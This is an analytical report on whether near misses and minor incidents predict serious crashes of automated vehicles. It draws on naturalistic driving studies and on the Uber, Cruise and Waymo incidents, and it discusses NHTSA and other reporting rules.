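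Guo and colleagues also found that adding near-crashes to crashes consistently made risk factors look less dangerous than they were. Suppose drowsiness triples crashes but only doubles near-crashes. If alert drivers have 1 crash and 10 near-crashes over some distance, drowsy drivers would have 3 crashes and 20 near-crashes over the same distance. Counting both kinds of event together, drowsiness would appear to multiply the danger by 23/11, or about 2.1, when it really triples the crash rate. The extra data make the estimate more precise, and researchers can accept the bias when they only want to identify dangerous factors. It is a problem when they need to measure how much each factor raises the risk of a crash.

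The study by Guo and colleagues provides much less evidence about serious crashes, because they counted as a crash any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value statistics to the same recordings and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes in which the car struck a vehicle ahead, a very common type of collision, and near-crashes of the same type, so the near-crashes were not simply milder versions of the crashes. They also concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving road safety.

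In SHRP 2, a later and far larger project, more than 3,000 privately owned vehicles covered almost 50 million miles in six parts of the United States over three years, according to Kusano and colleagues. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a public dataset drawn from the project, has 1,874 crashes and 6,924 near-crashes, or fewer than four near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car analysis. Part of the difference may come from how people classified the events, since a near-crash has no impact to measure and its severity is hard to rate, as *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) notes.

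*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) describes a study in which people rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2. The researchers compared these near-crashes with ordinary driving and with crashes at four levels of severity. They concluded that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes when studying events of moderate and high severity. The evidence is weakest for extreme crashes, for which they called for more work to make near-crashes a valid substitute.

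Kusano and colleagues reviewed SHRP 2 videos of near-crashes that began with a pedestrian crossing the road. In 24% of those they classified, one vehicle slowed, prompting the pedestrian to cross, and then hid the pedestrian from a second vehicle in the next lane. The same situation made up only about 1% of comparable crashes in national records. The 24% represents just ten near-crashes, but that many would be extremely unlikely if the true share were 1%. Police reports may fail to mention the first vehicle, so the crash figure could be too low. If the crash figure is right, a company that set its priorities by counting near misses would give this situation far too much weight.

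### Roads with more hard braking

Hard braking provides much more data but reveals less about each event. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, January 2026), a study led from Google Research, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. It compared braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's software for connecting phones to cars, with ten years of police-reported crashes. The data covered about 100,000 road segments and 1.3 million crashes in California, and about 65,000 segments and 430,000 crashes in Virginia.

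Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after Li and colleagues allowed for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. On one short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area, traffic joins and leaves within about 100 m. That stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways.

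But the link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model's coefficient for the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia (2^0.23 = 1.17) and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a very weak link can be. An engineer could use hard braking to help choose which roads to inspect first in Virginia, but in California it would add little to what the engineer already knew about the type of road.

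The study also cannot show that a rise in hard braking comes before a rise in crashes, because the braking data cover only September 2025 and the crashes happened over the previous decade. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can reflect only conditions that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. They also did not separate serious crashes from minor ones.

Antonsson, by contrast, argues that acceleration data don't indicate risk, since drivers sometimes steer smoothly into a collision, and a skilled driver may brake hard to avoid a child who runs into the road. This is a good reason not to judge a driver by one hard stop, but it doesn't contradict the Virginia findings, because a junction that often forces people to brake hard can be dangerous even if every driver reacts correctly.

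Automated vehicles can record near misses in more detail. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) used traffic data that such vehicles recorded at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They represented each vehicle as a rectangle and calculated how long it would take to touch another vehicle or the kerb if it kept the same steering angle and acceleration. They then applied extreme value theory to the shortest time in each encounter to estimate short-term crash risk at each site.

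The model scored 0.89 for encounters between vehicles on the stretches between junctions and 0.82 at junctions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For encounters with kerbs, it scored 0.79 between junctions and 0.75 at junctions. These are good scores, but Anis and colleagues define crash risk as the chance that the time to contact falls below a critical threshold. A model can predict that well without predicting recorded crashes. Automated vehicles collected the data, but the results are about the safety of a street in Miami, not the vehicles' software.

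### Warnings in the last few seconds

On a much shorter timescale, a near miss can also be a sign that the encounter itself is about to become a crash. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues trained a model to recognise such moments without any examples labelled as crashes or as dangerous (*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026).

The model learns from ordinary driving how much space people usually leave between vehicles in a given situation. It rates an encounter by how unusually small the gap is. If only one driver in 10,000 comes that close at the same speeds and angle, the rating is high. The model doesn't use a single threshold for every road, because a gap of 5 m is normal in a queue but very unusual at 100 km/h. Adding data on the road surface and the vehicles' movements over the previous second improved the results.

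Jiao and colleagues tested the model on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. The basic version, which used only the vehicles' current motion, scored 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of dangerous events a model catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. Its median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 m in that time, and with a reaction time of half a second it can stop in about 21 m on a dry road. Half of the warnings came less than 2.6 seconds ahead, so some would have left too little time to stop.

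The result is impressive for a model trained without crash labels. But the test events included both near misses and crashes, and the model only had to recognise danger as it developed, so the result does not show that near misses predict crashes in the longer run. As with other detectors of rare danger, false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in everyday traffic.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that how unusual an encounter is does not always show how dangerous it is. Two removal vans passing at walking pace may be unusually close but in little danger, while a dangerous gap looks normal on a motorway where everyone follows too closely. Their model learns from comparisons instead. For example, it learns that the moments just before a crash are more dangerous than earlier moments in the same recording.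 They report that it gave earlier warnings and fewer false ones on the 100-Car and SHRP 2 data. Unlike Jiao and colleagues' model, it needs recordings of dangerous events to learn from.

### What carries over to an automated driving system

None of these studies tests whether the near misses of an automated driving system (ADS) predict its own serious crashes. The 100-Car and SHRP 2 findings are about human drivers, the braking and Miami results are about places, and the warning models rate single encounters, mostly between people.

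Some of this should apply to driverless cars. A freeway junction where people merge and brake suddenly is difficult for any vehicle. Kusano and colleagues expect human road users to keep creating conflicts with automated vehicles much as they do with one another. Data about people can therefore help a company estimate how often its cars will have to respond to other people's mistakes. The data are much less useful for estimating how well the cars will respond, or how often the cars will create the danger themselves.

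Even if near misses and crashes have the same causes for human drivers, researchers need separate evidence that this condition holds for an ADS. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, give the example of an ADS that brakes late because it failed to recognise an object. From outside, this looks like late braking by a driver distracted by a phone, but the cause is different. Researchers therefore cannot assume that late braking after a recognition error leads to a crash as often as a distracted driver's late braking does.

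Because the cars in a fleet share software, they may all repeat the error behind a single near miss, as the second Waymo car in Phoenix did. One near miss can therefore justify an investigation even if the overall rate is low and falling. But near-miss counts from before a software update may no longer apply.

An ADS may also have few near misses before it crashes. In many human near misses, somebody notices the danger late and brakes or swerves. A car that never detects a pedestrian does neither, so if the pedestrian doesn't react either, only timing determines whether they collide. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to pass the point where the pedestrian is crossing, and the pedestrian takes 1.3 seconds to cross the car's path. They collide if the pedestrian arrives within a particular span of 1.8 seconds, and miss by less than a second if the pedestrian arrives up to a second before or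 after that span, which is 2 seconds in all. That gives only about one near miss for every crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car data. Some pedestrians would jump clear, which would raise the ratio, but a company that expected dozens of near misses before the first injury could be badly mistaken.

The company might not count those near misses. If it calculates time to collision (TTC) from what the car detected, it will have no TTC for a pedestrian the car failed to detect. To find such cases, it needs an independent record, such as footage from a roadside camera, or a larger model that examines the sensor data afterwards.

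Hard braking has the opposite problem, because an ADS may brake hard when there is no danger. In simulated tests, Autoware overreacted to most vehicles that cut in front of it. Such braking can still cause a rear-end collision, but it doesn't mean the car nearly hit something ahead. If a company rewards engineers for reducing the number of hard stops, they could make the car brake more gently, and it would then take longer to stop when a child runs into the road.

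TTC needs adjusting too, because an ADS can react faster than a person. Suppose a car is 20 m from a slower vehicle and closing at 10 m/s, which gives a TTC of 2 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds has 8 m left and must brake at over 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. An ADS that reacts in half a second has 15 m left and needs to brake at only 3.3 m/s². The same TTC is a near miss for the person but fairly routine for the ADS, provided it has recognised the vehicle.

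A direct test would count one fleet's near misses by type, then check whether the types that became more common also led to more crashes. This would be very slow for serious crashes, since Waymo had only three in 271 million miles, or one per 90 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 25 serious crashes before the increase and 50 after it, which means about 2.2 billion miles in each period. At five million miles a week, each period would last more than eight years. The same test for crashes with injuries of any severity, of which Waymo had 183, would need only about 37 million miles, or seven to eight weeks, per period. A company could run that test now for its most common types of injury crash, but a positive result would not prove that near misses also predict deaths.

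## Minor incidents before serious crashes, and who has to report them

Statisticians will need years to establish whether near misses predict serious crashes of automated vehicles. Investigators can find out sooner whether anyone knew, before a particular serious crash, of a smaller incident with the same cause. An earlier incident counts as a missed warning only if it exposed the weakness that later caused harm and somebody able to fix that weakness knew about it.

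### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving the car at about 44 mph. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software interpreted the woman in the six seconds before the crash.

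| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
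| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and had no estimate of her speed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves nearly 8 m in 5.6 seconds, so a continuous record would have shown that she was crossing. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

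When the software detected the emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the emergency would have cut the speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

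Uber's earlier collisions gave little hint of a problem with pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

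The relevant warnings came from encounters without contact. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. People at Uber therefore knew that pedestrians crossed in places where the software did not account for them, but the company relied on the operator to respond.

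Uber also knew that some operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers seldom checked footage from the in-car cameras unless somebody reported a possible violation, and nobody had reported this operator. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed.

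Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about safety. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller also wrote that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* says Miller had reported a near crash in November 2017 and urged the company to investigate, but was ignored.

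Miller was right about the operators, and the email reached people who could have stopped the tests. The complaints that journalists quoted were general, though, and did not single out pedestrians. Miller's count is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's list, which averages two incidents a month. Damage every other day would mean about 14 in February. Even within one company, the number of incidents depended heavily on what people counted, and Miller may have included trivial scrapes and cars that people were driving manually.

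### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation report that Cruise commissioned. It describes two failures, the first of which was a failure to anticipate danger. While the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. The software then predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that they might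 collide. She re-entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the car hardly slowed and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The second failure came after the impact. The collision detector wrongly registered a side impact, and within a twentieth of a second of stopping, the car began to pull over, before a remote assistant could look. One of its cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, but it had not detected a person. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

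San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews and traffic. In August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and a passenger in the car was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to scale back. Those incidents had little to do with the dragging.

Incidents involving pedestrians resembled the crash more closely. Two weeks after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) cites two reports of injured pedestrians, one of them from the October crash itself, and two public videos of cars encroaching on pedestrians. These concerns match the first failure but not the second.

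According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. The company's recall addressed only how the car behaves after a collision. Cruise could have fixed the causes of all 1,108 conflicts without contact and still left the dragging fault in place.

According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that without the software update, its cars might have had another crash this dangerous once in every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving five million miles a week could expect such a crash every two to 20 weeks, but a small fleet might never have a milder one first. Engineers could still have foreseen the danger without any earlier incident, since a collision can obviously leave a person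 under the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves.

Staff at Cruise also failed to pass on news of the dragging reliably. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and seem to have known about it almost immediately. The crisis team in San Francisco had to work out what had happened on its own early the next morning. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees knew but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators that day. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials.

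### Minor damage that led to a fix

Cruise had handled a simpler fault much better. One of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023, and Cruise had updated every affected vehicle by 25 March. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) records no other collision from the same cause.

After the incident with the towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo responded in a similar way and corrected the software in every car within about a month. Nobody can prove that this prevented a serious crash, but the same wrong forecast could have caused a car to hit a towed vehicle with people inside, or a person standing beside one.

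Waymo took about two years to correct software that let its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The first collisions happened in 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo released the corrected software late that year. In May 2025, it recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because of the collisions. It had identified 16, none with an injury. A single bump against a chain may look like a fluke, so how quickly a company acts may depend on whether somebody groups similar incidents together and sees the pattern.

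### A child in Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* summarises the NTSB's account. The girl got out of the last of five cars in a queue and moved quickly into the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph, and Waymo says it had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

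Waymo can fairly say that its car braked quickly for a child hidden by the queue, but the investigation described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) concerns whether the car should already have been going more slowly near a school with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The speed limit was 25 mph, and the crash happened about 40 feet outside a 15 mph school zone. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 17 mph but less than 4 m from 10 mph.

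If Waymo's software drives too fast wherever parked cars may hide children, the collision was a mild version of a crash that could kill, but it is much weaker evidence of future risk if the car did as well as a careful driver could. Waymo's cars had also illegally passed stopped school buses, but those incidents involved failing to obey a signal, so they are weak evidence of how the software drives where a child may be hidden.

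### The danger of hindsight

Investigators who look back from a serious crash will usually find something that resembles a warning, but they are less likely to notice all the similar incidents that led to nothing. Cruise had about 220 pedestrian conflicts for every collision with a pedestrian. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, notes that the 100-Car study of human drivers recorded 8,295 lesser incidents alongside 69 crashes. Such incidents are so common that a company could not run a service if it stopped its fleet after each one.

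Miller's email also looks more prophetic because of the fatal crash five days later. Managers at other companies have probably written similar emails that no journalist published because nobody died.

A fairer test is whether the company had a sensible way of reviewing incidents before the crash. Review takes little work considering the harm it might prevent. At 20 minutes each, an engineer could review all 1,113 of Cruise's pedestrian conflicts in about 370 hours, or nine weeks' work. Uber clearly fails this test, because it had cameras pointed at its operators and rarely looked at the footage. In Cruise's dragging case, by contrast, no known earlier incident had exposed the fault, so the company's mistake was in its design and hazard analysis.

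### What companies must report to NHTSA

Outsiders would have struggled to spot the warnings in Tempe, and current federal rules would not require Uber to report most of them. The main rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must consider reporting a crash if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended. The deadline depends on the harm:

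- **Within five days:** a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with an ADS, the list also includes any crash after which a vehicle needs towing.
- **By the 15th of the following month, for vehicles with an ADS only:** other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000. Crashes with less damage also count if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it hit another vehicle or object.

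A robotaxi company must report a bump that causes $500 of damage and hurts nobody if its car ran into another car, but not if another driver ran into its stationary car. It must also report collisions such as those with the towed pickup and the gates if they cause any damage.

Events without contact, such as the Austin car passing the school bus and the Waymo cars driving into closed freeway lanes, are generally not reportable. The one exception is when an automated vehicle's braking or steering allegedly contributed to another vehicle's impact, which can make it "involved" in the crash even if it touched nothing.

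The definition can exclude even events that injure someone. Reed describes an automated shuttle in Utah that made an unnecessary emergency stop in 2019 and threw a passenger to the floor, bruising and cutting the passenger's face. Because the shuttle hit nothing, such an event does not appear to count as a crash under the order.

NHTSA can still learn about these events in other ways. Its Cruise investigation relied partly on videos from social media. The agency can also demand internal records, but only after something has made it suspicious enough to open an investigation. For example, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) asked Cruise about its cars' behaviour near pedestrians.

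A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from April 2025 and will expire in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### California, the United Nations and Britain

California collects more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies testing automated vehicles to report, within ten days, any collision that causes damage or injury, and to submit an annual count of disengagements. The regulation that Antonsson quotes defines these as occasions when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over, so they can occur without a collision. In 2025, the department proposed replacing this count with reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. Since July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777,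 has also allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. These notices give officials a record of some dangerous driving that does not end in a crash.

In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving, under which manufacturers would monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. The European Union's 2022 regulation already has a similar system. Its definition of a "non-critical occurrence" includes an emergency manoeuvre to prevent a collision, so it covers at least some near misses.

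Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves much of the detail to later regulations, which will largely determine which events companies must report when no contact occurs. The Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

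### Seven kinds of event

Reed's report, published by the British transport laboratory TRL, proposes seven categories of events involving low-speed automated vehicles. Only the first corresponds to what NHTSA calls a crash.

| Category | Example | Must a US company report it to NHTSA? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A car hits a cyclist | Yes, if it meets the order's criteria |
| Near-collision | A car brakes or swerves violently to miss a cyclist | No |
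| Safety critical event | A car brakes harder than normal, but not violently, to avoid a crash | No |
| Proximity conflict | A car passes a cyclist much too closely and neither reacts | No |
| Non-conflict critical incident | A car veers into an empty oncoming lane | No |
| Safety-relevant violation | A car runs a red light | No |
| Road rule violation | A car stops in a box junction and holds up traffic | No |

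Reed divides collisions into five levels, from a wheel touching a kerb to a death or serious injury. The response should match the severity. A company might only mention a minor violation in its regular safety report, but after a death it might stop the whole service until it understands the cause.

Proximity conflicts are especially important for driverless cars because they include the near misses in which the car never detected the other person. The car's own data may not reveal these events, and Reed recommends also using outside evidence, such as footage from street cameras and other people's dashcams.

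Reed also separates lagging measures, which record harm that has already happened, from leading measures, which may indicate harm to come. The lagging measures are collisions serious enough for a police report. Less serious events are leading measures if they are statistically associated with those collisions, but nobody has yet shown this association between an ADS's less serious events and its own serious crashes. Hard braking is difficult to classify because it may indicate poor perception or planning and is also undesirable in itself. Reed adds that some fatal crashes follow driving that looked low-risk, so no threshold will catch every warning.

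### What aviation does differently

American pilots and other aviation workers can report close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Antonsson describes as voluntary and confidential. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. This encourages people to report errors that others may not have noticed.

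Robotaxi companies are in a different position because their cars record most of what happens and the companies keep the recordings. Waiving a penalty for a company that hands over evidence it already holds is a bigger concession than waiving one for a pilot who voluntarily reports a mistake. A confidential reporting system might be more useful for employees. With one, an operator who kept meeting jaywalkers, a manager whose warnings went unanswered or a contractor who had watched the dragging could have told an outside body without going through their superiors.

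In aviation, lessons from one company's incidents also reach other companies. Self-driving companies could benefit from the same practice because their cars use the same roads, even though their software differs. If one company's car misreads a badly towed pickup, its competitors could test the same scene in their simulators within days.

### Should companies report more?

The Tempe case supports wider reporting. Uber's 37 recorded incidents would have revealed little about the fatal weakness, but a few descriptions of how the software responded to jaywalkers might have helped to identify it. Regulators could also notice patterns across companies that no single company sees. These reports could be useful even if the number of near misses doesn't predict the number of deaths, because one well-described event can be enough to expose a fault.

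Developers have reasonable objections. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, points out that near misses have no widely accepted definition, so companies that chose their own thresholds would report totals that nobody could compare. Regulators can set a common threshold, but Simpson thinks they will need experience on real roads to choose a good one, and it may have to vary between situations.

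Totals can mislead even when the definitions are identical. Simpson notes that a car in a dense city may disengage more often than the same car on a quiet motorway. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes mislabelled Level 2 driver assistance as an ADS, or the reverse. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026) objects that "crash" is a loaded term that covers many events a manufacturer cannot influence. Marsh runs a company in the field, but Uber's record supports the point, since other vehicles struck Uber's in 33 of its 37 incidents. A regulator could deal with this by publishing who hit whom and how far each fleet drove in each kind of traffic.

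Trade secrets are harder to handle. Under NHTSA's order, companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Outsiders often need those items to understand what went wrong. Recordings of near misses could reveal even more, including what the car detected and how it planned its path. Companies could give the recordings to the regulator in confidence and publish only a description of the traffic situation.

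A duty to report near misses could also put the companies that look hardest for them at a disadvantage. Suppose one fleet has 100 near misses and detects 90, while another of the same size has 200 and detects 60. The second fleet would appear safer because it reported fewer near misses, although it had twice as many. Its managers would have little reason to improve detection, because that would make their figures look worse.

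These objections are strongest against public rankings based on near-miss counts and weaker against a requirement that companies give a regulator recordings of specified events, such as every known proximity conflict with a pedestrian. The regulator could also check what share of near misses each company fails to detect by having independent reviewers watch a random sample of its driving. If the reviewers found 50 near misses and the second company had detected 15 of them, its detection rate would be about 30%. Dividing its 60 reported events by 0.3 gives an estimate of 200, so the company would no longer look better because it detected fewer near misses.

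## Robotaxis passing stopped school buses and whether fixes hold

Reports of minor incidents prevent serious crashes only if companies can fix the faults that caused them. Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped school buses is a good test case, because the company, a school district and two federal agencies all documented it. Waymo found a fault within weeks and updated every affected car, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

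When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign swings out from its side. Texas law requires drivers approaching the bus to stop and stay stopped. Children may be about to cross in front of the bus, which can hide them from other drivers.

### Two useful functions that clashed

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. That feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

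Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopping or already stopped for a school bus now calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Both functions are reasonable, since a car that never made way would obstruct buses, and better predictions should prevent collisions. But the software had no firm rule for choosing between making way and staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's update added one, so its cars no longer put making way first.

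If this account is right, earlier mileage could not have revealed the fault. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, the miles driven on older software clearly did not predict how safe the cars would be around school buses.

Some of the violations may have happened before the August release. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine by Waymo cars since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any that came before the release must have had another cause.

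### From the first event to the recall

The first event that Waymo links to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, about a week after it deployed the release widely. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a more alarming event in Atlanta on the same date. A Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's report does not name a city, so it may describe this event or a different one.

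NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta car. The agency had only that incident on file, but it reasoned that there had probably been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers were already examining a rise in such events and identified the cause that month. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

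Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known event. That was quick compared with the roughly two years it took to correct the software that caused its cars to hit gates and chains.

The December recall was the formal notice for software that Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier, not a second repair. Austin's school officials mention the November update and the recall as separate efforts, and Koopman counts two failed fixes, but the recall report describes only one fix.

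### The school district's count

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) kept its own count. It had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The October figure below comes from NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the last figure comes from School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*.

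| Date | Violations recorded in Austin since August 2025 | What Waymo had done |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 | Identified the fault |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Updated every affected car |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Filed the recall and tested cars with the district's buses |
| About March 2026 | 25 | |

The November figure appears in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo. In it, the district complains that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but that cannot explain the violations in January.

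The numbers are too small to show whether the update helped a lot, a little or not at all. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. Over the next eight weeks, about three of which were holidays, the district added five more to its count. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight in the remaining five weeks, but chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

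The district's count also includes events that the recall may not cover. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus. The recall report describes cars that slow or stop and then drive on.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

The best-documented recurrence, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. A remote assistant misread the bus's signals. The NTSB's preliminary report shows that the Waymo car initially did better than the people around it, as it was the first vehicle to stop. It had been travelling towards the bus on an undivided road, in clear weather and daylight.

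Three other vehicles then passed the bus, and a fourth did so while the Waymo car waited for the assistant's answer. When the Waymo car drove on, the vehicle behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask the assistant, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant got the answer wrong, and it is still investigating this and other incidents in Austin.

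The November update may have worked as intended this time, since the car stopped and waited. But a car that then moves off is just as dangerous to a child beside the bus whether the cause is a bad prediction or a bad answer. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

### Four hours in a car park

The district had already tried to help in early December, when Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the tests lasted four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told Ekbatani.

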